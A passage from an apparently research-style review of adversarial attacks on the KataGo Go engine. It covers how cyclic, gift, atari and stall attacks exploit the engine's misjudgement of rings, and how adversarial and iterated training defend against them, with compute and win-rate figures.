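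The theoretical case for growth comes from Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*. They picture a game's possible strategies as a spinning top standing on its point. Height represents overall skill, and width represents the room for loops like rock-paper-scissors. The top is wide in the middle and narrows towards both ends.

A perfect Go player who takes each colour equally often scores at least half against any opponent, so it can't be part of a loop in which every player usually loses to the next. A player who loses to everybody can't be part of one either. Between these extremes, there are many ways to be fairly good at a game, each with its own weaknesses, and one player may happen to be strong where another is weak. As players get closer to perfect play, they have fewer weaknesses, so the loops should shrink.

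Czarnecki and colleagues found this shape in all nine real games they examined. *JiangJun* (2023), which describes an AI for Xiangqi (Chinese chess), later found it in data from more than 10,000 games played on an online platform. Loops were most common among players with middling ratings, and also appeared among the training checkpoints of an AlphaZero-style Xiangqi engine.

KataGo is far better than any human, so on this account it should sit in the narrow upper part of the spinning top, where loops are small. Wang and colleagues point out that the loop of beginner, adversary and KataGo doesn't fit this expectation.

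The spinning-top model could still be correct. It predicts that cycles of strategies that beat one another become less common as play approaches perfection, and nobody knows how far KataGo is from perfect play. An engine may be much better than humans and still be at a level where these cycles are common.

The Xiangqi evidence also comes from people playing ordinary games, and probably none of them spent a million games learning to beat one fixed opponent. Loops can seem absent among the strongest players only because nobody has trained the specialist that would complete one. The theory gives a reason to expect exploits to disappear eventually, but it doesn't predict how strong an engine has to be before they do.

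### KataGo from 6 blocks to 60

KataGo's developers moved to a larger network whenever the old one stopped improving quickly enough. The table shows one checkpoint of each size. The parameters are the network's weights, and the last column gives the number of self-play positions available for training by that checkpoint.

| Network | Channels | Parameters | Training positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 blocks | 96 | 1.0 million | 6.6 million |
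| 10 blocks | 128 | 3.0 million | 67 million |
| 15 blocks | 192 | 9.9 million | 150 million |
| 20 blocks | 256 | 23.4 million | 1,228 million |
| 40 blocks (the 2022 network) | 256 | 46.6 million | 2,899 million |
| 60 blocks (December 2022) | 320 | about 109 million | 3,057 million |

The 60-block network's parameter count is an estimate. In this family of networks, the count grows with the number of blocks and the square of the number of channels, which gives 46.6 million × (60/40) × (320/256)², or about 109 million.

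From the first row to the 2022 network, the number of parameters grew 47-fold and the training data 440-fold. Playing strength also grew, although the last increase in size added little. Wang and colleagues thought the 60-block networks might be up to 150 Elo points stronger than the 2022 network, enough to win about 70% of games against it, but these networks had played too few rated games for a confident estimate.

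### Attacks that need no training

The simplest test uses programs that follow a fixed script. Besides the Random and Edge programs described earlier, Wang and colleagues wrote two others. Spiral starts at the edge and fills the board in a fixed anticlockwise order, and Mirror copies the opponent's last move, reflected across a diagonal of the board. Each program also passes if its opponent has just passed and it would win if the game ended there.

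The larger network did much better against the scripts. The 20-block network without search lost every game to Random and to Edge, while every script won less than half its games against the 40-block network.

But these results mostly reflect a single mistake, passing too early, which the larger, longer-trained network made less often. When the researchers added the rule that stops KataGo from doing this, the 20-block network lost only to Mirror, and the 40-block network lost to Mirror only very occasionally. The other scripts had been winning because of the early passes.

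The 40-block network still did so when an opponent had learned how to provoke it. After about 20 GPU-days of training, the pass adversary beat it almost every time. For this weakness, the larger network was an improvement because an attack now needed a small amount of computing instead of none, but testing only against scripts would have made the network look far safer than it was.

### Attacks carried from one network to another

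If making networks larger and training them longer only removed weaknesses, each network's weaknesses would all be present in its predecessor. An attack on the 40-block network should then work at least as well on the 20-block network, which is weaker and has had less training.

Wang and colleagues trained one adversary against each of the two networks, then played each adversary against both. Each adversary did better against the network it had trained on, however much search the victims used, so the one trained on the 40-block network did better against the stronger network than against the weaker one.

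For much of its training, the pass adversary won more than 90% of games against both the 20-block and 40-block networks. As it continued to practise against the 40-block network, its win rate against the 20-block network fell to around 22%.

This is good evidence that the networks differ in more than the number of their weaknesses, but it doesn't quite show that the 40-block network had acquired new ones. An adversary learns to steer a particular opponent into a weakness, so it can fail against another network that has the same weakness but plays different moves beforehand.

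The cyclic attack transferred better between networks. The finished adversary, trained mainly against the 40-block network, also did well against the 20-block one. Both networks seem to have this weakness, so doubling the number of blocks and more than doubling the data didn't remove it.

Attacking a larger network doesn't seem to have taken much more compute either, at least when the network plays without search. By about 220 million training steps, the cyclic adversary was consistently beating both the 20-block and the 40-block network. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the first checkpoint to beat the 40-block network took 164 GPU-days to train, less than 1% of the compute used to train that network. However, the Go expert who studied the adversary's progress sampled games only about every 55 million steps, so the adversary may have started beating the 20-block network somewhat earlier.

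### Why the smallest network resisted

The 6-block network is the exception. Although it is the weakest in the table, the adversary's training showed that attacks don't transfer between it and the larger networks in either direction.

Wang and colleagues' expert looked at five games against each opponent at each stage. The early wins against the 6-block network followed no consistent plan that a human could describe. The network misjudged liberties in many kinds of position, and the adversary exploited these mistakes wherever they came up.

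Later the adversary developed the attack described in the previous section, which uses kos and loose stones against large groups. The attack worked against the 20-block and 40-block networks, but the adversary's win rate against the 6-block network began to fall.

The expert didn't think the small network understood these positions any better. It was more inclined to play safe when far ahead, capturing loose stones and making other simple defensive moves even when they were unnecessary and more valuable moves were available elsewhere. Some of those captures happened to rescue the large group. The adversary also still won some of these games, which would be surprising if the network could detect the trap.

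Human beginners similarly often defend groups that are already safe, because they can't tell whether a defence is necessary. Most of these moves are wasted, but occasionally one saves a group. Stronger players learn to leave safe groups alone and play somewhere more valuable. KataGo has learned to do this too, and the cyclic attack depends on it leaving alone a group that it wrongly evaluates as safe.

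Getting better at Go can therefore make an engine easier to exploit. Each unnecessary defensive move loses a few points in an ordinary game, so training discourages the habit, even though it also protected the engine from its own misjudgements. This explanation is a hypothesis based on a small sample of games, and nobody has tested it, for example by making a large network defend more often. Tseng and colleagues make the same point about people when they define human robustness. They describe a beginner who captures stones that are already dead and is harder to trick as a result, but who loses this protection on learning that the capture was pointless.

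### The 60-block network

The last 60-block network without any training on cyclic positions came out on 16 December 2022. When searching with 200 visits per move, it lost all 50 games to the original cyclic adversary, which had never trained against a 60-block network. The 95% confidence interval for the adversary's win rate is about 93% to 100%.

Comparing the 60-block network with the 2022 network is probably the most useful way to separate the effect of size from that of training. The 60-block network has more than twice as many parameters, but only about 5% more training data existed by the time it came out. KataGo networks of every size learn from the same pool of games contributed by volunteers. If size were the main obstacle, one might expect the larger network to do noticeably better.

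The comparison has some defects. The 60-block network had trained for only 57% as many steps as the 2022 network, so it may not have made full use of its size. The adversary also already won nearly every game against the 2022 network. Fifty games at 200 visits could reveal a large improvement in the 60-block network, but probably not a small one.

The adversary's 6-block network has only about a million parameters, roughly a hundredth as many as the 60-block network. Wang and colleagues suspect that it sometimes misjudges rings too. But even a network this small can learn to set up and capture rings when its training is full of them, so it is unlikely that KataGo's networks were too small to handle rings. Judging every ring correctly may be harder, though, than exploiting one opponent's mistakes.

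### Longer training at a fixed size

KataGo's network size and training increased together, so their effects are hard to separate in its largest networks. The small convolutional engine that Tseng and colleagues trained for comparison with their transformer shows the effect of training length more clearly. It kept the same 10 blocks and 3 million parameters throughout, so its checkpoints differ only in how long they had trained and on what games.

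The researchers played the original cyclic adversary against these checkpoints and compared the results with each checkpoint's playing strength. The network became more vulnerable as it got stronger, and the pattern was similar for the transformer.

The transformer also grew during training. The gains that Tseng and colleagues report after the first 4-layer stage add up to about 740 Elo points, measured at 256 visits. Each switch to a larger network briefly reduced the transformer's vulnerability, because the new network started with random weights and at first played nothing like the old one. The vulnerability returned quickly as the new network learned from its predecessor's games.

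Those games may have passed the problem on, because they contain the smaller network's mistakes about rings. KataGo's shared collection of games has the same drawback. A larger network could in principle learn the correct rule from the few games where someone captured a ring, but most of its training games would support the wrong rule.

These results don't show that exploitability always rises with strength. The adversary was trained against the 2022 KataGo network, and its attack works only if the opponent surrounds its stones roughly as KataGo does. A beginner-level checkpoint might escape the attack because it never surrounds them. The new engines may therefore have become more vulnerable partly because they learned to play more like KataGo. The researchers also tested the adversary they had trained against the finished transformer, but it would naturally do best against checkpoints close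 to its target. Measuring how exploitable each checkpoint was would require training a new adversary against each one.

### Separating size from data

The best evidence on the effect of network size when the amount of data is equal comes from after December 2022, when KataGo's training began to include some cyclic positions. Wang and colleagues tracked the original adversary's win rate against networks with 40, 60 and 18 blocks. All three learned from the same games and became resistant to this adversary at roughly the same rate per additional training position.

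The 18-block network uses a newer design, so the number of blocks is a poor guide to its strength. It has 26.4 million parameters, about a quarter of the estimate for the 60-block network, but it plays better than either older design when given equal computing per move. Neither the newer design nor the 60-block network's extra size had much effect on how quickly the networks learned to resist the attack. The examples in the training data seem to have mattered far more. That conclusion applies only to one familiar adversary, and the networks might have differed against a new one.

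A cleaner experiment would train networks of several sizes for equally long on the same games, without adding any cyclic positions, and then train a fresh adversary against each. This would probably take a lot of compute, given how much the original cyclic adversary needed. The results could also be hard to interpret. Tseng and colleagues note that this adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a method that worked against deep search. With a fixed compute budget, one network might look safer than another only because its adversary hadn't yet found such a method.

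In May 2024, the KataGo project began releasing stronger, larger networks with 28 blocks and 512 channels. Tseng and colleagues did not attack these because they would have had to merge a new version of KataGo into their own modified code. They chose the strongest 18-block network from the same month instead. Testing the 28-block networks would show whether the attack still works on larger networks, but it couldn't isolate the effect of size, because KataGo's training had included cyclic positions for more than a year by then.

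## KataGo's adversarial training and the attacks that got past it

Larger networks and more ordinary self-play had not fixed the cyclic weakness, so in December 2022 KataGo's developers began training against it directly. This is a form of adversarial training, which adds positions or games from known attacks to a system's training data. KataGo soon stopped losing to the adversary that had exposed the weakness. Researchers then trained four new adversaries, and each won a large share of its games against a retrained network.

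### Starting games from cyclic positions

The defence starts a small share of KataGo's self-play games from positions that already contain a ring. KataGo then plays both sides, and the network learns from these games as it would from any others.

This avoids a problem with ordinary self-play, where two copies that both evaluate a ring as safe will seldom attack it. If the game starts with the ring surrounded and short of liberties, the capture is only a few moves away, and a search can find it even when the network's evaluation is poor. The ring's owner loses, and training on that result lowers the network's estimate of the owner's chances in that position. In later games, the search can use the corrected estimate a few moves earlier, so the correction can spread back to positions where the ring could still escape.

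Wu initially wrote these positions by hand, and their share was 0.08%, or one game in 1,250. Wu later added positions that online players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

That small share still amounts to thousands of games. KataGo's training site lists about 4.7 billion training positions from 95 million games, or roughly 50 positions per game. Self-play added about 266 million positions, or about 5.4 million games, between the last network without cyclic training and the network of May 2023. A share of 0.08% would be about 4,300 of those games, and a share of 0.3% about 16,000. By May 2024 there had been about 25 million new games, 0.3% of which is 76,000. By comparison, the original adversary had trained on about a million games.

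### Why the share was so small

Wu seems to have kept the share small partly because this was a trial. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, he called it a "very early experiment" to see whether adding a tiny percentage of such positions would force the network to learn them.

Large rings are so rare in ordinary games that even a 0.08% share might nearly double the number of examples. Wu concluded in *Go has been un-solved* that a few tenths of a percent could be enough for the network to start learning, at least for some kinds of ring, because its judgements improved early.

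Starting a larger share of training games from contrived positions would probably have made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary games. Most people use the engine to play or analyse normal Go, and those training games use computing that could have gone towards improving it at that. A network trained on too many doomed ring-shaped groups might also start defending groups that were safe. Tseng and colleagues, who later used a much larger share in their own training, write that they were more willing than KataGo's developer to accept weaker play in ordinary games.

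KataGo also learns more per game from hand-made positions than from playing an adversary from an empty board, because play starts close to the critical moment. But someone has to understand the attack well enough to write the positions, so the training covers only the kinds of ring that Wu and other players have already thought of.

### How the original adversary fared

The May 2023 network had received five months of this training. Playing without search, it won 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) against the original adversary, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. The 2022 network had lost every such game. With 600 visits per move, the original adversary won none of 400 games against a network trained on cyclic positions, so the adversary's true win rate in that setting is probably below 1%.

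In these tests, the adversary was still playing the strategy it had learned against the 2022 network. Wang and colleagues then resumed its training against the May 2023 network. After 1,155 more GPU-days, it won 47% of games against that network at 4,096 visits. KataGo had learned to handle the rings that the old adversary built, but with modest further training the adversary found others that KataGo still misjudged.

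### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues then attacked the strongest KataGo network of December 2023, which had trained against the cyclic attack for a year. They wanted to know whether it had other weaknesses. The original adversary already relied on the cyclic attack, so they started from one of its early checkpoints, which beat KataGo in a different way.

The resulting attack doesn't use a ring of stones. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, predicting that it can capture one back, but the rules then forbid the recapture. Go players call this exchange "sending two, returning one".

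A small corner example shows how it works. Black, the adversary, has a nearly dead group that includes stones at A2 and B2. White, the victim, has stones at B1, C2 and D1. The points on either side of B1 are empty.

| Step | A1 | B1 | C1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | empty | White | empty |
| White adds a stone at A1 | White | White | empty |
| Black plays C1 and captures both stones | empty | empty | Black |
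| White wants to play B1 and capture C1 | empty | White | empty |

The last row is identical to the first, so the superko rule forbids the recapture and White has to play elsewhere. Black then plays B1, which protects the stone at C1 and turns A1 into an eye. If Black's group has another eye, it is now alive.

White could have avoided this by leaving A1 alone or connecting at C1. Giving up the stones would be pointless even without a superko rule, since the exchange would only return the board to its earlier position. The mistake is odd because KataGo trains under superko rules, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves they currently forbid. This may be partly because the ban takes effect only after Black captures, so it isn't marked when White decides to give up the stones.

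*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' project website, describes one such game. KataGo played White with 512 visits, and its estimated chance of winning was 98% by move 24. The adversary made some incursions into White's territory that should eventually have failed. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, which did no harm, and it repeated the mistake several times. After move 263 the adversary had an eye at the top of the board, and another such offer there would let it save its whole group. KataGo made that offer at move 344. It did the same on the left side at move 366, which decided the game, and the adversary won by 10.5 points.

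The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network playing with 512 visits, well above the threshold for superhuman play. Training the adversary took 1,865 GPU-days, including the training of the checkpoint it started from, or about 6% of the compute used to train the network. The attack was much less effective when KataGo searched more.

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had learned the original cyclic attack, also learned this one, but he beat KataGo with it only when the engine had a single visit. His attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. He could still set up the shapes and hold enough of the board, but KataGo didn't offer the stones. The researchers suspect that the adversary also balances the value of moves elsewhere, which would be difficult for a person to judge. KataGo would then rate no other move much higher than offering the stones, but wouldn't search that move deeply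 enough to find the danger.

### Two new cyclic attacks

The gift attack showed that KataGo had other weaknesses, but rings remained the more reliable way to beat it when it searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues took the adversary that had won 47% against the May 2023 network and trained it further against the December 2023 network. The new version, which they call the continuous adversary, won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. It characteristically creates a particular arrangement of stones inside the ring.

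In one game against KataGo searching with 65,536 visits per move, the adversary claimed an area in the centre, which KataGo had loosely surrounded by move 98. The adversary completed the inside shape at move 122, then gradually closed in from outside while KataGo joined up its ring. KataGo's last chance to escape came at move 210, and it lost the ring seven moves later.

Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy this attack and beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits. In his failed attempts, KataGo detected the danger in time. In the successful one, he made a second threat, to cut off a string of stones trailing from the ring, with a move that also filled one of the ring's liberties. KataGo let him take those stones, apparently because connecting them would have doomed the whole ring. It could still have saved the ring by capturing some of the stones inside, but it played elsewhere.

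In February 2024 Wu added positions from the gift attack and the continuous attack to KataGo's training. The strongest 18-block network of May 2024 had therefore trained on both for about three months, in addition to the earlier cyclic positions. Tseng and colleagues continued training the adversary from the May 2023 attack, this time against the newer network. The resulting "big adversary" won 75% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 56% when it searched 16 times as much.

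This adversary makes a wider, longer ring than earlier adversaries did. In one game it opened with a loose framework facing the centre, then played around the edges of the future ring for more than 50 moves while also playing on the other side of the board. It also connected some of its outer stones to give them more liberties, which may have pushed the capture further ahead than KataGo was searching. By the time KataGo closed the ring itself at move 198, it was too late to save it.

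Pelrine found this version of the attack easier, and after only two failures he used it to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. He chose that network over the newer one so that he could compare the difficulty of the attacks. His game suggests that KataGo had learned something about rings from the training, because at one point it made an eye for its ring while there were still points to gain elsewhere. This wasn't enough, and KataGo later missed a move that would have forced a local stalemate and given it time to rescue the ring.

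### The cost of each attack

The table compares the four generations of KataGo with the cyclic adversary that researchers trained against each. The costs are in V100 GPU-days.

| KataGo network | Months of cyclic training | Victim's cost | Adversary's cost | Ratio | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0 | 21,681 | 2,223 | 10.3% | 97% |
| May 2023 | 5 | 25,888 | 3,378 | 13.0% | 47% |
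| December 2023 | 12 | 33,482 | 4,476 | 13.4% | 65% |
| May 2024 | 17 | 41,511 | 3,671 | 8.8% | 75% |

Between the first row (2022) and the last (2024), the victim's training compute grew by a factor of 41,511 / 21,681 = 1.91, and the adversary's by 3,671 / 2,223 = 1.65. The adversary used about 10% as much compute as the victim in both rows, but its win rate fell from 97% to 75%.

The win rate dropped by half in the first five months but then rose in each later row, even though KataGo kept training on more cyclic positions. The rise probably doesn't mean that KataGo was becoming easier to exploit, because each row has a different adversary, the later ones built on earlier attacks, and the adversaries' training schedules differed.

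The adversaries' compute totals also include the training of their ancestors. All three later adversaries descend from the original one, so every row includes its 2,223 GPU-days, and the last two rows also include the 1,155 used for the May 2023 attack. The continuous adversary took 4,476 − 3,378 = 1,098 GPU-days of extra training. The big adversary took only 3,671 − 3,378 = 293, less than 1% of the compute used to train the network it beat.

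The compute needed for an attack depends on what the attacker already has. Someone starting from nothing would have to train the whole sequence of adversaries, each built from the one before, unless they found a shorter route. Someone who already had the previous adversary could get past the latest defence with 293 GPU-days of compute.

The victim's training compute needs similar care, because nearly all of it went to ordinary self-play. KataGo's training from December 2022 to May 2024 took about 18,400 GPU-days, and at most a few tenths of a percent of the games began from cyclic positions. A constant ratio between attack and victim compute therefore doesn't show that the defence kept pace with the attack. The same number of games would have increased KataGo's training compute, and probably its strength, even if none had contained a cyclic group.

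### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The latest network that Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024. The update log on KataGo's site records a new 28-block network in March 2026, which an outside contributor trained with a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. In April, the project added a 40-block network with 768 channels and started using it to generate self-play games. If parameter count still scales with blocks and channels as before, this network has about 235 million parameters, nine times as many as the one that lost to the big adversary.

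KataGo has also released transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, a post by AI Sensei, reports that they give significantly stronger analysis and misread complicated fights less often. AI Sensei sells Go analysis and has a commercial interest in that claim, and the post doesn't discuss cyclic groups. Tseng and colleagues' transformer misjudged cyclic groups, but its training data contained no cyclic positions. KataGo's new transformers may do better if they were trained on the project's shared games.

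The update log has no entries on cyclic positions, either as a continuing part of training or as a problem the developers have solved. The site's Elo ratings don't show whether the weakness remains, because they come from games between KataGo networks. A network could raise its rating without facing an opponent that tries to make it build a ring.

KataGo is probably harder to beat with the known attacks than it was in 2024, because it has trained on more data since then. By July 2026 it had about 2.9 billion training positions from after December 2022, compared with 1.3 billion in May 2024. If the share of cyclic games has stayed the same, it has trained on more than twice as many of them. The reports from players in 2026 add little evidence, since Shin Jin-seo won his two games by ordinary play and Ke Jie was probably describing the attack from 2023. We can't tell from the extra training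 or from these games how KataGo would do against an adversary that trained against it today.

### Whether more of the same would work

Soon after the first cyclic attack, a poster in the Go forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS* asked whether KataGo's weaknesses were like those of image classifiers. Training a classifier on doctored pictures protects it against those pictures, but slightly different ones still fool it. The poster thought Go might be different, because every attack so far had belonged to a category that a person could name, such as passing too early or misjudging rings. If there are only a few such categories, an engine could learn them one at a time until no obvious weaknesses were left. It wouldn't have to learn any of them perfectly, since search could correct the remaining errors once the network's judgment was roughly right.

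KataGo's record gives this hopeful view some support. A few thousand practice games, or perhaps tens of thousands, were enough to stop an attack that had taken 2,223 GPU-days to find. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing compared with finding it, and that training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go engine completely. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, adds that the new attacks took more computing to find than attacks on an undefended KataGo. Cyclic games were also only a tiny share of KataGo's training games, so the training hardly tested how far the method could go.

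A less hopeful view is that the training only moves the weakness, because KataGo still missed the next variation afterward. The rings of 2023 and 2024 differ from the original in size and in the stones inside them, but these differences matter little to a human. An amateur can answer all of these attacks by capturing the inside stones first, since they have few liberties and cannot escape.

A commenter on *Go has been un-solved* imagined an extreme version of this. A network loses to rings in the top left corner, so it learns to guard against them there. The adversary moves to the top right, and the network learns to defend that corner but forgets the top left. The two could go round the four corners forever. Unlike this imagined network, KataGo has kept its old defences but not extended them far enough, since the networks that lost to new adversaries could still beat the original one.

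The hopeful view therefore depends on how many kinds of ring there are and how well training against one kind protects against others. If each new batch of positions protects against a wide range of similar attacks, attackers should run out of ones that take little compute to find. The 293 GPU-days for the big adversary are a bad sign, since that attack came after Wu had added positions from both previous attacks. But this is only one case, and the attackers may have been lucky or chosen a better training schedule. A fairer test would use many more adversarial games and respond to each new attack with another round of defence.

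## Repeated rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues tested iterated adversarial training, a more intensive version of KataGo's defence. An adversary finds an attack, the engine trains against it, the adversary looks for a way to beat the retrained engine, and the cycle repeats.

### How the rounds work

The researchers started with the 2022 KataGo network as the victim and the original cyclic adversary as the attacker. Each of the nine rounds had two halves:

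1. The victim trained while the adversary stayed fixed. It played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the other 82% against itself, to preserve its general strength.
2. The adversary then trained by victim-play against the new victim, which now stayed fixed.

All games began from an empty board, so nobody had to write positions by hand.

The researchers chose to make 18% of the games adversarial based on earlier trials. When self-play supplied 80% of the training data or less, the network often became much weaker, and when it supplied 95% or more, the network was slow to learn the defence. They chose 90% of the data, which is a larger share than self-play's 82% of the games because a self-play game produces data from both sides, while a game against the adversary produces data only from the victim's side. Out of 100 games, the 82 self-play games supply data from 164 sides and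 the 18 adversarial games from 18, so self-play supplies 164 / 182, or about 90%, of the data.

The researchers stopped training each victim when its win rate levelled off, then hand-picked a strong checkpoint from a stable stretch. They used a looser rule for adversaries, stopping when the adversary won most of its games against a victim with a certain number of visits or had used up its compute budget.

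Both players kept their weights from one round to the next. The victim also kept its old games, because its pool of recent training data was large enough to hold every earlier round. The researchers hadn't planned this, but it probably helped the victim retain old defences. The adversary's pool was smaller, and each round's games pushed out those from the round before.

| Round | Victim's training (GPU-days) | Adversary's training (GPU-days) | Most victim visits in adversary's training |
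|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

The ninth adversary was a test of the finished defence, so no victim trained against it.

### Results within the loop

Each victim soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on, but rarely reached 100%, even though its opponent played ordinary Go badly. In the first round, the victim's win rate levelled off after 14 GPU-days, and the researchers continued training to 61 GPU-days in the hope of reaching 100%. The victims also stayed vulnerable when they searched very little. With 8 visits, the final victim won only 74% of games against the eighth adversary.

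With at least 16 visits, each victim could usually beat all the earlier adversaries too, so the victims kept their old defences as they learned new ones.

The ninth adversary still beat the final victim in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The original adversary had won 97% of games against the starting network at 4,096 visits, so nine rounds of defence had helped, but the final victim was still far from robust.

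The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did badly against their victims when those victims searched with 16 or more visits, probably because the adversaries had got stuck refining a poor attack. The ninth adversary went on to beat every victim in the series, including those three, even when they searched deeply. If the researchers had stopped after round 8, they might have concluded that the engine was close to safe.

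The ninth adversary took 7,337 GPU-days to train, counting the earlier adversaries it was built from, which is 26% of the final victim's 28,296. About 6,300 GPU-days are in both totals, because the victim's figure includes every adversary the victims trained against, as well as the 2022 network and the nine rounds of defence. An attacker who already had the eighth adversary would have needed only the last 1,005 GPU-days, or less than 4% of the victim's total.

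### How the rings changed

All nine adversaries captured rings, but they set them up differently. The first made a small living group inside the ring, and the second made a very large one. Usually the victim surrounds a few stones in its own territory, but the fourth to sixth adversaries claimed an area themselves and let the victim invade it. The invading stones then cut off a small group and closed the ring around it. The seventh and eighth put kos inside the ring. The ninth began with two kos, then replaced them with a small diamond of stones, which the victim surrounded with a square.

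### The atari and stall attacks

The ninth adversary had an unusual advantage, because its ancestors had trained against every intermediate version of the victim. A real attacker would probably see only the finished engine. To simulate this, Tseng and colleagues took the early checkpoint that had first beaten the 2022 network without search and trained it against the final victim alone.

This new adversary won 81% of games when the victim had 512 visits. Training it took 1,401 GPU-days, about 5% of the compute used to train the victim. After around 500 GPU-days it was already winning over 60% of games at 256 visits, sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit the undefended network. Deeper search was a much better defence, though, and the adversary won only 4% of games when the victim had 4,096 visits.

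The researchers call it the atari adversary because it leaves many of its own stones in atari. It also gets the victim to build a long ring held together by bamboo joints, each made of two pairs of stones facing each other across a one-point gap. The opponent normally can't separate the pairs, because if it plays on one of the two points between them, the owner connects at the other.

Once the ring is short of liberties, the adversary threatens to split one of the joints. The victim connects, as it would in almost any other game, but this fills one of the ring's last liberties, and the adversary captures the whole ring on its next move. The victim could have avoided this by capturing one of the stones in atari.

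The researchers then trained another adversary starting from the finished original, expecting a stronger attack. After only 211 more GPU-days of training, it won 91% of games at 512 visits but 5% at 4,096. This "stall" adversary passes on its first few moves and later captures a ring that is often about six points across.

Passing first as Black should lose at once, since White can pass too and win by komi. The victim didn't pass because a KataGo setting stopped it from passing that early. With the setting off, the attack no longer worked when the adversary played Black. The researchers think an adversary trained with the setting off would have found another cyclic attack. This seems likely, given how many others were found.

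These variants are no harder for a human to answer than the original. Capturing the stones inside the ring still works, whether they form a diamond or contain a ko. To counter the atari attack, a player only has to avoid filling in their own last liberties while there are stones to capture.

### What the defence cost

The final victim is weaker at ordinary Go than the network it started from, losing 66% of their games when both used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues put its rating at 5,017, 107 points below the starting network's but still far above any human's. The adversarial games may not explain the whole drop in strength, because the researchers also switched off several features of KataGo's normal training, such as handicap games and varied rules.

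Finding the attacks also took far more compute than defending against them. The nine adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days of new training and the nine victims took 282, a ratio of about 18 to 1. Without the ninth adversary, which no victim trained against, the ratio is still about 15 to 1.

Ordinary matches are also a poor test of a defence. The final victim resists the original attack far better than the starting network, but it loses to that network head to head. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports a similar gap in the card game Legends of Code and Magic, where closely matched agents scored 28 points apart against an opponent trained to beat them. That result comes from a single training run for each defence.

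### Why defending against one attack is cheap

An attacker has to search a huge space of strange play for something that works, and may get no useful wins for hundreds of GPU-days. The defender doesn't need to search this way, because its opponent repeatedly steers games into the positions that the network evaluates wrongly, and each loss shows which evaluation to correct. Games for training the defender also take less compute, since the victims trained with 300 visits per move and the adversaries often faced victims using more.

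The same repetition probably makes the defence narrow. An adversary tends to settle on one kind of ring, so the victim can stop losing by learning that this kind is dangerous. Learning to count the liberties of any ring would also work, but training gives no extra reward for it until an adversary uses a different kind. This explanation fits the results, though nobody has confirmed it by examining the victims' networks.

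The victims' training in the loop gave them some protection against an adversary they had never played. The continuous adversary, which Tseng and colleagues had trained against KataGo's December 2023 network, won only about 5% of games against the loop's final victim. Resistance to this adversary grew over the first four rounds and then levelled off. By contrast, the loop's ninth adversary won 36% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. The victims' extra training may therefore have protected them more broadly than KataGo's did. But each adversary was playing an opponent it had not trained against, so these results are only weak evidence.

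### A larger collection of attacks

Tseng and colleagues suggest training on many more attacks, which would take a lot of compute. Their adversaries took an average of 568 GPU-days each. A hundred more at that rate would take about 57,000 GPU-days, or 2.6 times the compute used for the 2022 network, and nobody knows whether a hundred would be enough.

They therefore propose looking for attacks that need less compute. One candidate, which they did not test, is latent adversarial training, in which the attacker disturbs the numbers inside the network directly instead of finding moves that produce the same effect. The network then learns to play well despite the disturbance. This could be much faster than training a Go player to attack it, but it might train the network against internal states that no real game can produce.

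Another way to save compute is to search for bad positions without training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for varied situations where a given agent fails and works on any kind of agent. In Go, though, it would have to find positions that an opponent can actually bring about, which is harder to check because a ring takes many moves to build.

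Positions found this way could serve as starting points for self-play, as in KataGo's own defence. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) gives some support for that step. In long games where useful play is hard to discover by chance, agents trained from chosen starting positions reached low exploitability on a fixed compute budget. The games were simple enough to calculate exploitability exactly, so the result doesn't depend on how strong an attacker the researchers could train. In games with hidden information, the chosen starts could distort the strategy the agents learned, though the researchers offer a correction.

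### Training against a population

The loop in Go produced one adversary per round. Population-based training uses many opponents at once, in the hope that a player that can handle all of them will also handle a new one. Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested this in two small games in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*. They alternated between training *n* opponents, which differed only in their random starting weights, and training a main player against them. Then they attacked the main player with new adversaries.

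In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. An adversary learned to beat a self-play victim with, on average, less than 60% of the victim's training. Training a player with 80 opponents almost doubled the time an adversary needed to beat it, but used 81 times the compute of self-play because every opponent trained for as long as the main player. Adversaries that kept training eventually beat these players too.

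The results were better in Simple Push, where one player must infer from the other's movements which of two landmarks is the real target. Training against two opponents made the player significantly more robust, and adding more made no clear difference. Czempin and Gleave think this is because the game has only a handful of broad strategies. They also had to add a channel for meaningless messages before any adversary could exploit the self-play victim, so this weakness was fairly easy to remove.

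Czempin and Gleave argue that the extra computation is often acceptable, because a developer can limit how many games an attacker plays, and more self-play is of little use once it has stopped improving an engine. That is reasonable for small populations, but repeating the 2022 Go network's training with 80 opponents would take about 1.76 million GPU-days. If the number of opponents needed depends on how many broad strategies exist, as they suspect, far fewer might be enough, but only if at least one of them discovers rings.

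### Policy-space response oracles

Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, choose the opponents more carefully. The method keeps a growing set of strategies and repeats these steps:

1. Play the strategies in the set against one another and record the results.
2. Find the equilibrium of the game in which players may choose only from that set. This is usually a mixture of strategies.
3. Train a best response to the mixture and add it to the set.

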